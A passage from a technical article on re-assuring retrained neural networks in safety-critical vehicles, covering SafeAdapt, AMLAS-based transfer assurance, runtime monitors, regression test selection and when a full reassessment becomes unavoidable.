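*SafeAdapt* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning, guarantees safety in individual states rather than on average. It computes a box around the current parameters within which the system acts safely in every state on a list of safety-critical ones. If the current system fails in one of these states, no such box exists and the program stops. For a car, the list might contain recorded situations in which it has to brake. This is closer to what a safety case needs, but the guarantee does not cover states missing from the list.

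These methods matter most for perception networks, since developers can already change a planner freely behind a proved safety layer.

### Scaling human reassessment to the change

Reviewers of a retrained model also want to avoid repeating work that is still valid. Picardi and colleagues at the University of York propose a way to do this, which they call transfer assurance. It builds on AMLAS, York's method for assembling a safety case for a trained component. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it.

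Before the first release, developers go through the safety case, pick out the assumptions that might stop being true and design a monitor for each. In one example, a classifier is right 87% of the time and the safety case assumes that it meets a certain kind of object once every ten hours, so it makes a mistake about every 77 hours. If the object starts to appear once an hour, the classifier will make a mistake about every eight hours, although the network hasn't changed. A monitor that counts these objects would reveal the shift. Another could use GPS to flag detections of 30 mph signs on British motorways, which are almost certainly false.

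When a monitor raises an alarm, or developers want to improve the model, people assess what the change affects and write a change impact report. Picardi and colleagues don't expect software to do this, because it requires understanding why each assumption is in the safety case. Retraining may be unnecessary if the manufacturer can restrict the function instead. If retraining is necessary, developers plan it to preserve as much of the safety case as possible, for example by freezing some layers, and then repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS.

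For a detector retrained to find people in wheelchairs, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Evidence | What to do |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and requirements | Keep, after checking that they cover wheelchairs |
| Labels on the old images | Keep |
| New images and their labels | Check in full |
| Test results and proofs for the old weights | Repeat, unless a proof carries over |
| Monitors | Check that their limits suit the new network |

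The proposal is sensible about data and documents, where much of the human effort goes, but weaker on the network itself. Freezing the early layers keeps the features they compute, but changing only the last layer can still alter the score of every image. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly assuring such a model. They also have no guidance on when to collect new data, relabel old data or restrict the function. Freezing may help most by making a proof easier, since several of the mathematical methods work best, or only, when the early layers stay fixed.

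### Choosing which tests to repeat

Software engineers often select regression tests by change impact. If someone edits the code that calculates the time to collision, engineers can skip tests that never run this code, because the edit cannot affect them. This method does not work for a retrained network, because every test image passes through the changed weights.

Engineers have little reason to skip any stored images, since a computer that processes 100 images a second gets through 10,000 in under two minutes. They need to be more selective with tests on a track or in a detailed simulator, which may take weeks. After the wheelchair update, the obvious tests to choose are encounters with wheelchairs, followed by pushchairs, mobility scooters and bicycles, which look similar enough that the new training may have changed how the model handles them. Engineers can also run both models on recordings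 from the fleet, find the scenes in which the score for a real person has dropped most, and recreate those on the track.

Both choices depend on some idea of where the harm might be. Testing a random selection of the other scenarios can catch failures elsewhere. If 300 of these produce no new failure, then by the 3/p rule fewer than 1% of the other scenarios should produce one. That is a weak limit for emergency braking, so the selected tests can shorten the work only if stronger evidence, such as a proof or a full set of image tests, covers the rest.

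### When a full assessment is unavoidable

A new sensor changes the meaning of the network's input. For example, a camera with a wider lens makes a pedestrian at 50 metres look smaller. Images stored from the old camera then no longer represent what the network will receive, and ranges calculated from them no longer apply. Some of the data may still be usable, like the German images in Hawkins's example, but someone has to justify keeping it.

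A wider operational design domain needs a new assessment even if the weights stay the same. At SMIRK's top speed, its four-second limit corresponds to about 78 metres, just within the 80 metres that the detector's accuracy target covers. At 90 km/h, it corresponds to 100 metres, which is outside that range. Extending the domain to night or snow would affect the hazards, requirements, data and tests. The Lipschitz method can cover inputs slightly outside the old range, but night images differ from daytime images by much more than that.

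If the architecture changes, engineers cannot carry over any proof about the old network. The old tree of cases refers to ReLUs that no longer exist, a box of permitted weights does not cover new ones, and differential verification as Teuber and colleagues describe it needs two networks with the same number of layers. Engineers can still run both models on the same images and compare the results.

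A full assessment can reuse existing documents. For example, the hazard analysis for a braking system may stay almost the same when the network changes. But someone has to justify keeping each document, whereas after a small update the justification can focus on what changed.

Many small updates can also add up to a large one. Suppose the steering demand starts 0.5 degrees below its limit and each update may change it by up to 0.1 degrees. If engineers compare each version only with the one before, the sixth update can take the demand over the limit even though every version passed its comparison. A detector that is allowed a few new misses with each update can get steadily worse in the same way. Manufacturers should therefore compare every candidate with both the version now in the cars and the last version that passed a full assessment, and schedule a new full assessment before the margin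 runs out.
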